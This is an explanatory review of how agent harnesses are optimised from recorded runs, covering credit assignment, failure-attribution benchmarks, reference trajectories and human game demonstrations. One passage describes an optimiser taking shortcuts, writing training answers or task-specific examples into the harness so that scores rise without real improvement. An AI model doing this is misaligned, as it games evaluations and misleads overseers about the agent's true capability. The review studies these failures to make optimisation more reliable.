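# Credit assignment and shortcut learning when agent harnesses are optimised from reference trajectories

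## What an agent harness is and how it is optimised from recorded runs

An agent harness is everything around a language model that makes it an agent: the prompt that instructs it, the skills it can consult, the tools it can call and the control code that connects them. A language model alone takes in text and returns text, but inside a harness it can query a database, fill in a spreadsheet or repair a program over dozens of steps. Engineers still write and adjust most harnesses by hand. In harness optimisation, a program reads records of the agent's past runs and rewrites the harness based on what went wrong. The model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, stay fixed.

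The choice of harness can greatly affect an agent's performance. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair et al., 2026) cites a sixfold performance gap on one benchmark between different harnesses around the same model. Tuning a harness by hand is hard. *HARBOR* (Sengupta and Wang, 2026) describes four rounds of manual tuning on a coding agent at JP Morgan, using techniques that had each worked in earlier research. Without these additions, the agent solved 15 of 89 benchmark tasks. It solved 17 in the best round, a gain that could be due to chance, then 13 and 12 in the next two. One cause was a feature that shortened long tool outputs and cached the shortened versions, which the agent later retrieved, so it reasoned from incomplete text.

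### The parts of a small agent

For example, an agent might answer questions about a shop's sales by querying the shop's database. Its prompt contains a description of what the tables hold and an instruction to answer briefly. One of its two tools lists the columns of a table, and the other runs a query and returns the first fifty rows. The control code is a loop that sends the model the conversation so far, runs whichever tool the model calls, adds the result to the conversation, and stops when the model gives an answer or has used ten steps. The agent might also have a skill, such as a page of notes on how the shop records refunds, which the control code loads when a question needs it. Each of these parts is a component, and $\theta$ stands for all of them together.

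Researchers define the agent harness slightly differently. Lee and colleagues define it as a program that wraps the model and determines the model's input at each step. *HGM-Dual* (Paul, Quan and colleagues, 2026) lists prompts, tools and workflows. *HarnessEvolve* (Jiang, Chu and colleagues, Huawei, September 2026) also includes skills.

Suppose someone asks the agent how much the shop sold in March. The agent lists the columns of the orders table, writes a query, reads the total and answers. The step-by-step record of that run is its trajectory, which Jiang and colleagues write as $\tau = [(o_1,a_1),\dots,(o_T,a_T)]$, where $o_t$ is the observation the agent received at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the action it then took. A checker compares the answer with the known correct one and returns the outcome signal, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. This signal covers the whole run, so it is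 0 whether the query missed half of the orders or the query was right and the model miscopied the total.

The execution agent does the tasks. The optimiser is a program, usually also a language-model agent, that reads the execution agent's trajectories and edits $\theta$. Lee and colleagues used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as the optimiser.

### The objective, and why measuring it is expensive

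Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSaddler*, state the aim as finding the harness $\theta^*$ with the highest expected score $J(\theta)$. Written out as a weighted sum, that score is

$$J(\theta)=\sum_{q} p(q)\sum_{\tau} P_\theta(\tau\mid q)\,s(q,\tau).$$

The outer sum averages over tasks, where $p(q)$ is how often question $q$ comes up among the tasks the agent is meant to handle. The inner sum averages over runs, where $P_\theta(\tau\mid q)$ is the probability that the harness produces trajectory $\tau$ on question $q$. The same harness can produce different trajectories and answers for the same question because the model samples its words, and tools and environments vary. The score $s(q,\tau)$ compares the trajectory's final answer with the correct one.

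Nobody can compute $J(\theta)$ directly. It averages over tasks that nobody has collected yet, and no formula connects a sentence in a prompt, or a line of control code, to the score. What an optimiser can do is run the agent on a finite set $D$ of questions, $n_q$ times on question $q$, and average the scores of the recorded trajectories $\tau_{q,1},\dots,\tau_{q,n_q}$:

$$\hat J(\theta)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{q\in D}\frac{s(q,\tau_{q,1})+\dots+s(q,\tau_{q,n_q})}{n_q}.$$

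Every term in that sum is a complete run, with all its model calls and tool calls. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the problem as finding the best system using at most $B$ runs. *WHALE* (2026) runs each task only once per candidate harness, which saves runs but makes the estimates noisy. With 40 tasks and one run of each, the measured score of an agent whose true accuracy is 60% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so a three-point improvement cannot be reliably detected. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks. A search can also waste runs by repeating earlier ideas. Paul and colleagues examined an earlier optimiser's search for a better shopping agent and found that 41.8% of its edits repeated a pattern already tried, each requiring another full evaluation.

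Because scores are noisy, an optimiser that tries sixty harnesses and returns the top scorer selects partly for luck, and the winning score will overstate $J$. This is one reason why researchers divide their tasks into three sets. Training tasks supply the trajectories that the optimiser reads. Validation tasks are for choosing between candidate harnesses. Held-out tasks are used only at the end, to produce the score that the researchers report. The names vary from paper to paper. *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026), for example, applies "held-out" to the validation score used to decide which edits to keep, and has a separate test set for the final score. Lee and colleagues use only two sets. Their search set is used both to generate feedback and to rank the candidates, and the optimiser never sees results from the test set.

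### One turn of the loop

Most optimisers repeat a similar cycle. Suppose the sales agent runs a batch of 40 training questions and gets 24 right. The optimiser reads the 16 failed trajectories alongside the current harness. In nine of them, the query compared dates as plain text and so missed part of the month. The optimiser attributes this to the query tool's description, which omits how the database stores dates, and adds a sentence explaining it. The edited agent then runs the same 40 questions. If it gets 29 right, the optimiser keeps the edit. If it gets 23, the optimiser restores the old description and moves on to the next batch.

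Five extra correct answers out of 40 could still be luck, or the new sentence might help only on this batch. Agrawal and colleagues therefore take candidates that succeed on a small batch and evaluate them on a larger set of separate tasks. Yang and colleagues give their optimiser successful runs as well as failed ones, so that it proposes edits that preserve what already works, and they include rejected edits as examples of what to avoid. Lee and colleagues keep every candidate in an archive, and the optimiser can return to any of them.

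### From single prompts to whole harnesses

The cycle predates harness optimisation. *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, May 2023) applied it to single prompts for classification tasks such as detecting hate speech or sarcasm. Its method, ProTeGi, tried a prompt on 64 examples, showed the errors to a language model in groups of four and asked what was wrong with the prompt. The paper called the answer a textual gradient, by analogy with the numerical gradients that guide changes to a network's weights. The model then rewrote the prompt in a separate call to fix the stated fault. Prompts improved by 15.3% on average over their starting point. Each run in these experiments was one model call, so there was no sequence of steps to search for the error. *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, June 2024) extended the idea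 to systems with several parts and passed textual criticism back to the individual components. Both methods are old by now (ProTeGi ran on a January 2023 version of GPT-3.5), but current work still uses their vocabulary of gradients and batches.

GEPA, from July 2025, edits the prompts of a system that makes several model calls, each with its own prompt, but leaves the tools and the order of the calls unchanged. Its optimiser reads whole trajectories and any text the checker produces, such as compiler errors. Across six tasks, GEPA beat GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that changes the model's weights, by 6% on average while using up to 35 times fewer runs. This was a strong argument for editing prompts, especially for anyone who rents a model and cannot change its weights.

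In October 2025, *Agentic Context Engineering* (ACE), by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, shifted the target of optimisation to the context, meaning the instructions and accumulated notes that the model receives with each task. ACE keeps the context as an itemised playbook. Each item has an identifier and counters for how often it helped or harmed, and ACE adds new lessons as separate items. SkillOpt, from May 2026, edits a single skill document. Its optimiser can add, delete or replace passages, up to a set number of edits per step, and the finished documents are 300 to 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. When the execution agent used GPT-5.5, such a document raised accuracy on SpreadsheetBench, a set of spreadsheet tasks, from 41.8% to 80.7%. According to *GraphSkillAA* (2026), methods in this line mostly treat a text or a candidate as one piece, which makes it difficult to test or undo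 a change to a single field of a skill.

Meta-Harness (March 2026) came two months before SkillOpt but goes further, letting the optimiser rewrite any part of the harness, which is a single-file Python program. According to *HERO* (2026), which uses Meta-Harness as a point of comparison, the optimiser can change prompting, memory, control flow across several model calls and self-verification, among other things. It works in a file system that holds the code, scores and trajectories of every earlier candidate, and a typical run evaluates about 60 harnesses. Lee and colleagues also tested how much the recorded runs contribute. On text classification, an optimiser given only past code and scores reached a median accuracy of 34.6%. With written summaries of the runs added, it reached 34.9%, and with the raw trajectories, 50.0%. This was only one domain, and the smallest they studied, but the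 large gap suggests that summaries lose details an optimiser needs to find a fault.

### Three obstacles

Jiang and colleagues name three obstacles to reliable harness optimisation: credit assignment failure, shortcut learning and catastrophic forgetting. The terms come from older research on training neural networks, and their meanings differ slightly here because harness optimisation changes text and code instead of weights.

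Credit assignment is the problem of working out what is responsible for an outcome. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) treats it as learning, from limited experience, how much an action influenced a result that may come much later. This is credit assignment over time, such as finding the step that lost a game. *Time-Scaling Is What Agents Need Now* (2026) contrasts it with credit assignment over structure, which looks for the responsible part of the system. The standard example of structural credit assignment is backpropagation, an algorithm that works backwards through a network to calculate how much each weight contributed to an error.

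A harness optimiser has to identify both the step at fault and the component at fault. In the March sales run, the step may be the query. The component could be the prompt, if it misdescribes the table, or the tool description, or the code that cuts results off at fifty rows. Backpropagation cannot identify them, because a score has no derivative with respect to an English sentence, so a language model has to read the trajectory and work out what went wrong. Agrawal and colleagues call this implicit credit assignment, though in GEPA a fixed rotation decides which prompt to edit next, and the model only has to find what is wrong with that prompt. Jiang and colleagues also give the optimiser a successful run of the same task to compare with the failed one.

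*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut in general terms as a rule that does well on standard tests but fails when conditions change. One of its examples is an image classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them and misses a cow on a beach. Another is a system that appeared to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital took the scan, partly from a metal token in the image, and combined this with that hospital's pneumonia rate. The paper distinguishes shortcuts from overfitted rules, which fail even on new examples of the same kind as the training data. A shortcut works on those examples and fails only on data that differ systematically from them.

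Jiang and colleagues use the term more loosely. Their main cases are an optimiser that writes the answers to training tasks into the harness and one that fills the harness with task-specific examples. By the older definition, a memorised answer is overfitting. The difference matters because testing on held-out tasks will expose a sales agent whose prompt contains the answers to the training questions, but not one whose prompt includes "assume the year is 2025" if every question, held-out ones included, concerns 2025.

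Catastrophic forgetting is the rapid loss of old abilities when a network learns something new. Training on a new task moves the weights away from the values that suited the old one. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) traces the first demonstrations to McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) reduced forgetting by slowing changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks.

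The model's weights are fixed, so it loses no abilities, but an edit to the harness can still make the agent worse at tasks it used to handle. An instruction to read dates day-first may fix answers about orders but break answers about refunds if the two tables store dates differently. An edit can also delete what earlier edits added. Zhang and colleagues observed this on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday apps, where a language model rewrote the agent's entire context at every step. At step 60 the context held 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. After the next rewrite it held 122 tokens and accuracy was 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no accumulated context. A saved copy would restore the old text, but someone has to rerun the old tasks to notice the drop, and those runs use the same budget as the search for new edits.

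## Why a failed run does not show which component to change

Suppose an agent has to delete an outdated backup from a file server. At step 2 its planner, a model call with its own prompt, picks the wrong file. At steps 3 and 4 the agent looks up the file's size and prepares the deletion. At step 5 another model call reviews and approves the choice, and at step 6 a tool permanently deletes the file. The agent reports that it has finished, and the outcome signal is 0.

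A single score of 0 for the whole run does not help an optimiser reading this trajectory decide what to edit. Real runs also have far more than six steps that could have caused the failure. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes trajectories of dozens or even hundreds of steps in which a single early decision introduced the error.

The steps after a mistake are also misleading. The agent looked up the size of the wrong file and prepared to delete it, but both steps were correct given the earlier choice of file. *HPFA* (2026) points out that errors can spread from one component to the next, so a failure may become visible far from the component that caused it. Here the damage appears at step 6, four steps after the planner's mistake. Rewriting the deletion tool because it removed the file would not make the planner any more reliable.

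A few reruns can't reliably show whether an edit changed the right component, because the agent behaves differently from run to run. If the planner picks the right file 70% of the time and nothing else goes wrong, a rerun after a useless edit still has a 70% chance of succeeding, and five reruns have about a 17% chance of all succeeding. A useful edit can also look useless because the agent makes a different mistake later in the run.

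Even when the faulty step is known, the file to edit still has to be found. The planner's choice may come from its prompt, from a skill that explains how the company names its backups, from a listing tool that cut off the dates, or from control code that dropped an earlier message. Finding the source requires analysing what fed into the step. One file can also affect many steps. If the prompt describes the backup names wrongly, correcting the planner at step 2 of one run does not stop it from making the same mistake at step 9 or in a later run.

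### Two definitions of the responsible step

Researchers call this search failure attribution. They have mostly studied it in multi-agent systems, where model calls with different prompts and roles take turns, so identifying the responsible agent is the closest equivalent to identifying a component. Researchers do not agree on what the search should find. *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a 2026 survey, lists studies on identifying the responsible agent and step, the type of error, or a fault in the workflow. Two prominent benchmarks even define the responsible step differently.

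Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced the Who&When benchmark. They call a mistake decisive if correcting it would turn the failure into a success, and where a run contains several decisive mistakes they take the earliest. With $s(\tau)=1$ for a successful trajectory and $0$ for a failed one, the responsible step of a failed trajectory $\tau$ is

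$$t_{\text{fix}}=\min\{\,t : s(\tau^{(t)})=1\,\}.$$

Here $\tau^{(t)}$ is the trajectory that results from replacing the mistaken action at step $t$ with a correct one. The steps before $t$ stay the same, and the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness".

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look instead for the point of no return, the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails:

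$$t_{\text{lost}}=\min\{\,t : s(\tau_{\le t}\oplus\tau')=0 \text{ for every feasible continuation } \tau'\,\}.$$

The symbol $\tau_{\le t}$ stands for the run up to and including step $t$, and $\oplus$ joins a continuation onto it.

In the backup example, a correct choice at step 2, a proper review at step 5, or holding back the deletion at step 6 would each have saved the run. All three mistakes are therefore decisive, and the Who&When rule picks the earliest, step 2. The point of no return is step 6, because the agent can still change course until the tool runs.

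Just before the point of no return, some continuation still succeeds, so replacing the action at $t_{\text{lost}}$ with the first action of that continuation rescues the run. That makes $t_{\text{lost}}$ a decisive error too, so $t_{\text{fix}}$ can never come after $t_{\text{lost}}$. Between the two, the agent has already gone wrong but could still recover. In the example, this period runs from step 2 to step 6.

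Applying either definition takes more judgement than its formula implies. If every later action is also corrected, then correcting any mistake before the point of no return produces a success, even if that mistake was trivial and had nothing to do with the failure. Someone therefore has to judge how much of the later run to repair. The instructions to the Who&When annotators also differ from the formula. Annotators are told to identify the agent that made the most serious mistake and then choose one of that agent's steps, so an annotator who thought the careless review was the worst mistake would label step 5.

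Chen and colleagues also state a rule in words that does not match their formula either. If a later component is explicitly responsible for catching an error, they blame the step at which it misses the error. In the example that is step 5, even though the agent could still have stopped before deleting the file. The two papers therefore support three different labels. Comparing the failed run with a successful reference trajectory would add another candidate, the first step at which the two diverge.

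Another weakness of the point of no return is that many failures do not have one. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied agents serving simulated airline and retail customers. They replayed each failed run against a fresh copy of the database and looked for the earliest change after which the correct actions could no longer produce the desired result. They found such a change in only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%), with a share of nearly 40% for airline tasks and about 2% for retail. In the other failures, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a human while the goal was still achievable. The researchers had to label the point of giving up in those runs by convention, and that label does little to explain why the agent gave up.

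### Several repairs for one failure

Any of three edits would have prevented the wrong deletion. The optimiser could add a sentence to the planner's prompt explaining how to recognise an outdated backup. It could make the review at step 5 stricter, for instance by requiring the reviewer to compare the file's date with the task. Or it could change the control code so that the deletion tool asks the user for confirmation before deleting. These edits change different components, and each is an equally valid repair of this run.

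The two edits affect other tasks differently. The sentence in the prompt helps only when the planner confuses backups. The confirmation guard stops wrong deletions whatever their cause, but it also interrupts every correct one. Which edit raises the expected score $J(\theta)$ most depends on how often each kind of mistake occurs across the tasks, and a single failed run does not show this. An optimiser could therefore identify the responsible step correctly and still choose the less useful edit.

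*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang et al., 2025) reports the same problem in recorded failures. In one Who&When log, the agents made four attempts at a task, each with a new plan and its own errors. In the second attempt, the agent in charge told a browsing agent to click on a control that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. Both agents made mistakes, so blaming only one would give an incomplete account of the failure.

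Their debugging system, DoVer, tests diagnoses by intervention instead of scoring them against labels. It splits a failed log into its separate attempts, proposes a cause of failure in each, edits the plan or instruction at the suspected point and reruns the agents from there. On two sets of general assistant tasks, this turned 18% and 28% of failed attempts into successes. It confirmed or refuted 30% to 60% of the proposed causes, depending on the set, and left the rest undecided. Intervention suits an optimiser better than labels do because it tests whether a repair works, and the optimiser can use that repair without settling what was to blame. But it requires reruns, and a rerun may still succeed by chance.

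### How often models find the responsible step

Who&When contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 systems. CaptainAgent built most of these systems automatically, assembling one team of agents per task, and their logs are at most ten steps long. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of agents that browses the web and reads files. These logs are up to 130 steps long. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure.

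Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to find the same agents and steps. Showing the model the whole log at once worked best for naming the agent, with 53.5% accuracy. Revealing the log one step at a time, and stopping when the model saw an error, worked best for naming the step, with 14.2% accuracy. Given the whole log, the model named the right step less often on average than random guessing would have. On the longest logs, the accuracy of all the methods fell to nearly zero.

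These numbers are now out of date, and the prompt caused part of the difficulty. In tests where GPT-4o was given the correct answer, Ma and colleagues raised its step accuracy on the Magentic-One logs from 6% to 24% by numbering the steps and reminding the model of the annotators' instructions. A model that knows the labelling convention matches the labels better, even if it understands the failure no better.

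*Seeing the Whole Elephant*, published in April 2026, addresses a different weakness. The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not the prompt and messages it had received. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the logs, a developer could not reliably locate the error. In the backup example, such a log would show the planner naming the wrong file but not the listing it had read, so nobody could tell whether the planner had overlooked the dates or the tool had cut them off.

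The TraceElephant benchmark contains 220 failed runs from three systems: CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent (a single agent that repairs software). It records the input and output of every step, the tool results, and the system's configuration and code, and it includes an environment for replaying each run. Its labels cover functional parts such as planning and tool use as well as separate agents, so they match the components of a harness more closely.

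With GPT-4o as the model and the correct answer available, the best method that only read the record named the responsible agent in 65.9% of runs and the step in 30.3%. This method was an agent that could look up the input and output of any step. When Chen and colleagues gave it only the outputs, its agent accuracy fell to 54% and its step accuracy to 17%. Removing the inputs lowered accuracy more than removing the description of the system, though both mattered. The model, runs and labels stayed the same, so the missing information must account for the difference. Saving the inputs is an easy improvement for anyone building an optimiser, because the harness already assembles them.

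Replay added less, raising step accuracy to 33.3%. The method proposed up to three suspect steps, changed the input at each to avoid the suspected mistake, and examined the next three steps. Chen and colleagues did not run the tasks to the end, partly because chance variation builds up over a long continuation. They had also noticed that many failures came from the design of the system, so correcting one step did not guarantee success. An optimiser faces the same problem when a bad instruction affects the whole run.

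Early errors were especially hard to find in Magentic-One. The method identified 52% of the responsible steps in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third, where most of that system's failures began. A bad plan may look reasonable until a search based on it finds nothing, whereas a late error often leaves an obvious contradiction nearby. The other two systems did not show this gap between early and late errors.

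Newer models do considerably better on Who&When. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6. These models identified the right step in 43% to 52% of the short logs and 25% to 39% of the long ones. GPT-4o's best results in 2025 were 25.5% and 8.8%. Small open models scored 11% or less on the long logs under the same prompting, though the paper calls the newer models' lead over them modest. The percentages correspond to about 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so the highest and lowest scores on long logs differ by only four logs, which is too few to rank the five models.

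The small open models may encode more information about which step caused a failure than their answers reveal. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activations to pick out that step. With a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, the classifier found the step in 47.6% of short logs, against 14.3% for the best prompt. However, the classifier was trained on labelled logs, so it may have learned where in a run the labels tend to fall.

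Where the labelled decisive steps fall in a run can badly distort scores. On Naagarajan and Streif's data, a rule that always named the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time, because most of those agents had failed by giving up. On failures where replay had confirmed the decisive step, the same rule did little better than chance. They therefore recommend reporting how far a method beats the best fixed-position rule. The methods they tested showed no gain over that rule on the give-up failures, but several published systems clearly beat it on other data.

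### What disagreement among annotators does to the scores

In all of these scores, the human label counts as correct. The Who&When annotators marked between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain, then settled them by discussion. Before any discussion, agreement between Chen and colleagues' three annotators was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

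*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) kept the disagreement between experts instead of resolving it. Three experts independently reviewed 289 failed runs and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 16.2% were marked by all three and 56.1% by only one. Some of this disagreement comes from the task, since experts who may mark any number of steps will differ more than experts who must choose one. But some came from real differences over strategy. For example, one expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code.

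Disagreement between experts limits the score a model can be expected to reach. If two equally good experts name the same step in 70% of runs, an equally good model will score about 70% against either one's labels, and a model that scores 35% is halfway to expert level. No one knows this limit for Who&When or TraceElephant, because both published a single agreed label for each run. An answer rejected during discussion can still be reasonable. In the backup example, a model that named step 5 would get no credit against a label of step 2, although a stricter review would have saved the run.

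Ma and colleagues tried to measure the effect. They reviewed 29 Who&When runs and judged the label doubtful in 14, including seven where they found no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the doubtful ones. GPT-4o matched it in 44% of the clear cases and 24% of the doubtful ones. The samples are tiny, and the review began with a comparison of the models' answers and the labels, which may have made the reviewers more willing to doubt a label that a model had missed.

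In and colleagues go further and argue that the poor results on earlier benchmarks come from the single label, not from weakness in the models. They ran each model three times, ranked the steps by how often it flagged them as at fault, and compared this with a ranking by how many experts had marked each step. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on long runs and 0.79 on short ones, against 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. The models clearly find relevant steps, but 0.44 is well short of a perfect match, and an optimiser that can test only one edit needs the top-ranked step to be right.

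*VERSE* (2026), which describes a harness optimiser, tested the optimiser's diagnoses on 1,354 runs, each containing one fault that the researchers had inserted. The optimiser's first guess at the kind of fault was right in 62.0% of runs, but it named the exact step in only 36.9% and came within one step in 57.3%. No annotator had to judge where these faults began, so disagreement between annotators cannot explain the errors. On 208 coding runs that failed naturally, the optimiser's first choice matched a step flagged by human annotators in 22.6% of cases, compared with 9.7% for a random choice.

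An optimiser usually reads a batch of failures before making an edit, though, so it does not have to rely on one diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues found that even their weak 2025 methods correctly identified the agent responsible for the most failures when the results were added up over all the Magentic-One logs. Pooling works when the same component fails repeatedly and the wrong guesses are spread across other components, but not when the wrong guesses favour one component, as they would if the optimiser always blamed the tool that deleted the file.

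## Obtaining reference trajectories and checking that they are genuine

An optimiser that sees only failed runs can wrongly attribute every lost file to the deletion tool. A reference trajectory gives it a successful run for comparison, such as one where the agent deleted the right backup. The tool works the same way in that run, so the optimiser has to look for the difference in earlier steps. The reference trajectory must reach the correct result by steps the agent could repeat without help, because otherwise the comparison highlights the wrong difference.

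Researchers get references by showing the agent the answer, by recording people, or by keeping the agent's own successes.

| Source | Cost | Coverage | Characteristic fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-given runs | A known answer and a few extra runs per task | Tasks the agent can solve once it knows the answer | Steps that make sense only to someone who knows the answer |
| Human demonstrations | Expert time and a recorder that matches the agent's format | The few tasks that someone records | Moves that depend on skill or information the agent lacks |
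| The agent's own successes | Several runs per task | Tasks the agent solves sometimes but not always | Lucky successes, and differences that did not affect the result |

### Answer-given runs

Jiang and colleagues build their references before optimisation starts. The execution agent receives every training question with its correct answer and tries to produce a trajectory that reaches that answer. A separate evaluation agent checks that each attempt called suitable tools, used what they returned and reached the answer by valid steps. It rejects attempts that merely restate the answer. The first attempt that passes goes into a cache, and the optimiser retrieves it whenever the agent later fails that question.

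If five attempts fail, the task has no reference and the optimiser works from the failed run alone. It still estimates how severe the error was, what caused it and how to fix it, but it cannot locate the first divergence without a reference to compare against.

Obtaining the references takes few runs compared with the rest of the process. A batch of 40 tasks needs at most 200 runs in which the agent is given the answer, and these are done only once. Testing each edit takes up to 120 runs, because the edited agent repeats the current batch and the two before it.

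Reference trajectories also seem to matter a great deal. On CloudCoreNetwork-QA, an in-house set of questions about telecoms networks, the full method raised the accuracy of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model from 43.4% to 86.9%. Without references, accuracy reached only 57.8%. Removing any other part that Jiang and colleagues tested lowered accuracy by less.

However, removing the reference in that comparison also removed the correct answer, which appears at the end of the reference. The optimiser had only the question and the failed run. Some of the 29-point difference may therefore come from learning the right answer rather than from seeing a path to it. Giving the optimiser the failed run and the correct answer, but no reference, would separate the two effects. The published tests do not include that condition, and they cover only one model on one dataset.

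### How knowing the answer changes a run

Suppose the sales agent has to report how many orders the shop shipped in March, and can see the correct answer, 412. It counts 430 orders, tries leaving out the exchanges, gets 412 and stops. Every tool call is real and the final number comes from the database, but nothing in the question or the tables was a reason to leave out exchanges. The agent did it because 430 didn't match the answer it had seen, and without that answer it would have reported 430.

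The extra step may still be useful. If the shop never counts exchanges as orders, the harness should contain that rule, and adding it would help with other questions. But the difference may instead have come from 18 cancelled orders, with the number of exchanges matching by coincidence. An edit based on this reference would then give the agent a false rule. One trajectory isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but the optimiser could check whether excluding exchanges also gives correct answers to several other questions.

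The evaluation agent is poorly placed to catch this problem, because it checks whether the steps are valid and the fault lies in why the agent chose them. Let $h_t$ be everything the agent has seen before step $t$, apart from the answer $y$. An answer-given run draws its next action from

$$P_\theta(a_t\mid h_t,y),$$

whereas in normal use the agent draws it from $P_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)$. If an action has a probability of 30% with the answer and 0.1% without it, the agent will almost never take that action on its own. An edit has to supply whatever information would justify the action. Telling the agent to follow the reference more closely will not help. When an agent succeeds without seeing the answer, every action in its trajectory came from the normal distribution, so this particular fault cannot arise.

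### False, missing and outdated references

Jiang and colleagues do not report how often the evaluation agent errs or how many tasks they obtained a reference for. Both numbers matter because repeated attempts create more chances for the evaluation agent to accept a false reference.

For example, suppose there are 100 training tasks. On 70 of them, the agent finds a genuine path at the first attempt once it knows the answer. On the other 30 it never does, and only surrounds the answer with irrelevant tool calls. If the evaluation agent wrongly accepts one in ten of these attempts, the chance that at least one of five gets through is

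$$1-0.9^5\approx 41\%.$$

The cache will then hold 70 genuine references and about 12 false ones. But the optimiser uses a reference only when the agent has failed the task without the answer. If the agent fails the 30 hard tasks and ten of the others, the optimiser will use ten genuine references and about 12 false ones, so more than half of the references in use will be false even though the error rate is 10% per attempt.

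The remaining 18 hard tasks have no reference, so the optimiser has the least help on the tasks the agent finds hardest. If the agent fails even when it knows the answer, it may lack a tool or access to some data, or the recorded answer may be wrong. These tasks should go on a separate list for a person to inspect, since rereading the failed run may not reveal what is missing from the harness.

References also go out of date. The agent produces them with the initial harness, and the published algorithm never refreshes them, although optimisation can continue for 20 passes through the training tasks. On SpreadsheetBench, the optimiser added a new script to one of the agent's skills. A later run that uses the script will diverge from a reference produced without it, even if the script works correctly and the real mistake comes afterwards. If the optimiser treats this divergence as the mistake,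 it could undo its own improvement. Generating new references after an edit to a tool or script would avoid this and would take at most five runs for each affected task.

### Human demonstrations

A person can solve tasks that the agent never manages, without seeing the answer first. *DemoEvolve* (Che, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of people playing two long card games to improve harnesses for those games. In Balatro, the player forms poker hands to beat rising target scores and spends money on upgrades between rounds. In Slay the Spire 2, the player builds a deck while fighting through a series of floors. A purchase in either game can decide the outcome hundreds of actions later.

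Experts played the games normally while a modification to the software recorded what happened in the same format as the agent's trajectories. The researchers collected nine successful runs of each game, three on each of three seeds (a seed fixes the game's random events). The Balatro runs averaged 342 decisions and took 27 to 38 minutes, while the Slay the Spire 2 runs averaged about 390 decisions and took 39 to 55 minutes. The nine recordings for each game took between four and eight hours of play. Players could add comments but made only about one for every 50 decisions, so the recordings show what the players did much more fully than why they did it.

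The optimiser was Claude Opus 4.7, using the Meta-Harness method of Lee and colleagues. It had ten rounds to improve the harness around GPT-5.4. In the baseline condition it saw only the agent's own past runs. In a second condition it could also search the web for rules and strategy guides, and in a third it could also read the demonstrations. The agent never saw the demonstrations in the final test.

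Che and colleagues also tested the demonstrations without harness evolution. The nine Balatro recordings were about 68 times too long for a single model call, so Claude Opus 4.7 summarised them in passages of up to 500 words. The unmodified agent received all nine recordings' summaries at once in one version, and only a summary of what players had done at its current stage of the game in the other. The table gives the results on two held-out seeds, with three runs on each.

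| Condition | Balatro: mean round reached | Balatro: games won | Slay the Spire 2: mean floor reached | Slay the Spire 2: first act cleared |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Initial harness | 16.83 | 2 of 6 | 18.17 | 1 of 6 |
| Evolution from the agent's own runs | 16.33 | 2 of 6 | 23.17 | 3 of 6 |
| The same, with web search | 17.00 | 2 of 6 | 24.83 | 3 of 6 |
| The same, with demonstrations | 20.00 | 4 of 6 | 28.83 | 6 of 6 |
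| Recording summaries, no evolution | 16.17 | 1 of 6 | 18.17 | 1 of 6 |
| Stage summaries, no evolution | 16.83 | 1 of 6 | 14.67 | 0 of 6 |

The stage summaries raised the mean Balatro round from 17.00 to 20.56 on the seeds where the experts had played, but neither kind of summary beat the initial harness on the held-out seeds. This control rules out short written advice as the explanation for the gains. It does not show whether an agent that could search the full recordings while playing would do as well as one with an evolved harness.

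The amount of money held in Balatro may show what the demonstrations contributed. Saving money earns interest, but a player who never spends becomes too weak to survive. In rounds 19 to 23, the human players held 62 on average, compared with 7 for the initial agent, 14 for the version with web search and 55 for the version with demonstrations. Che and colleagues argue that a guide can include advice to save, while a recording also shows when a good player starts to spend. However, the averages count runs that have already ended as zero, so they partly measure survival.

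The evidence is promising but limited. Each held-out average comes from six runs, and the researchers ran the optimiser only once per condition, so another attempt could produce a better or worse harness. The gains over the initial harness were significant in both games, but the tests also included the three seeds on which the experts had recorded their play.

An edit can be selected even if it has no effect. In Balatro, the best harness evolved from the agent's own runs contained a new warning about certain cards. A coding error kept that warning out of all 517 requests the researchers inspected, so it could not have caused the harness's higher score during development.

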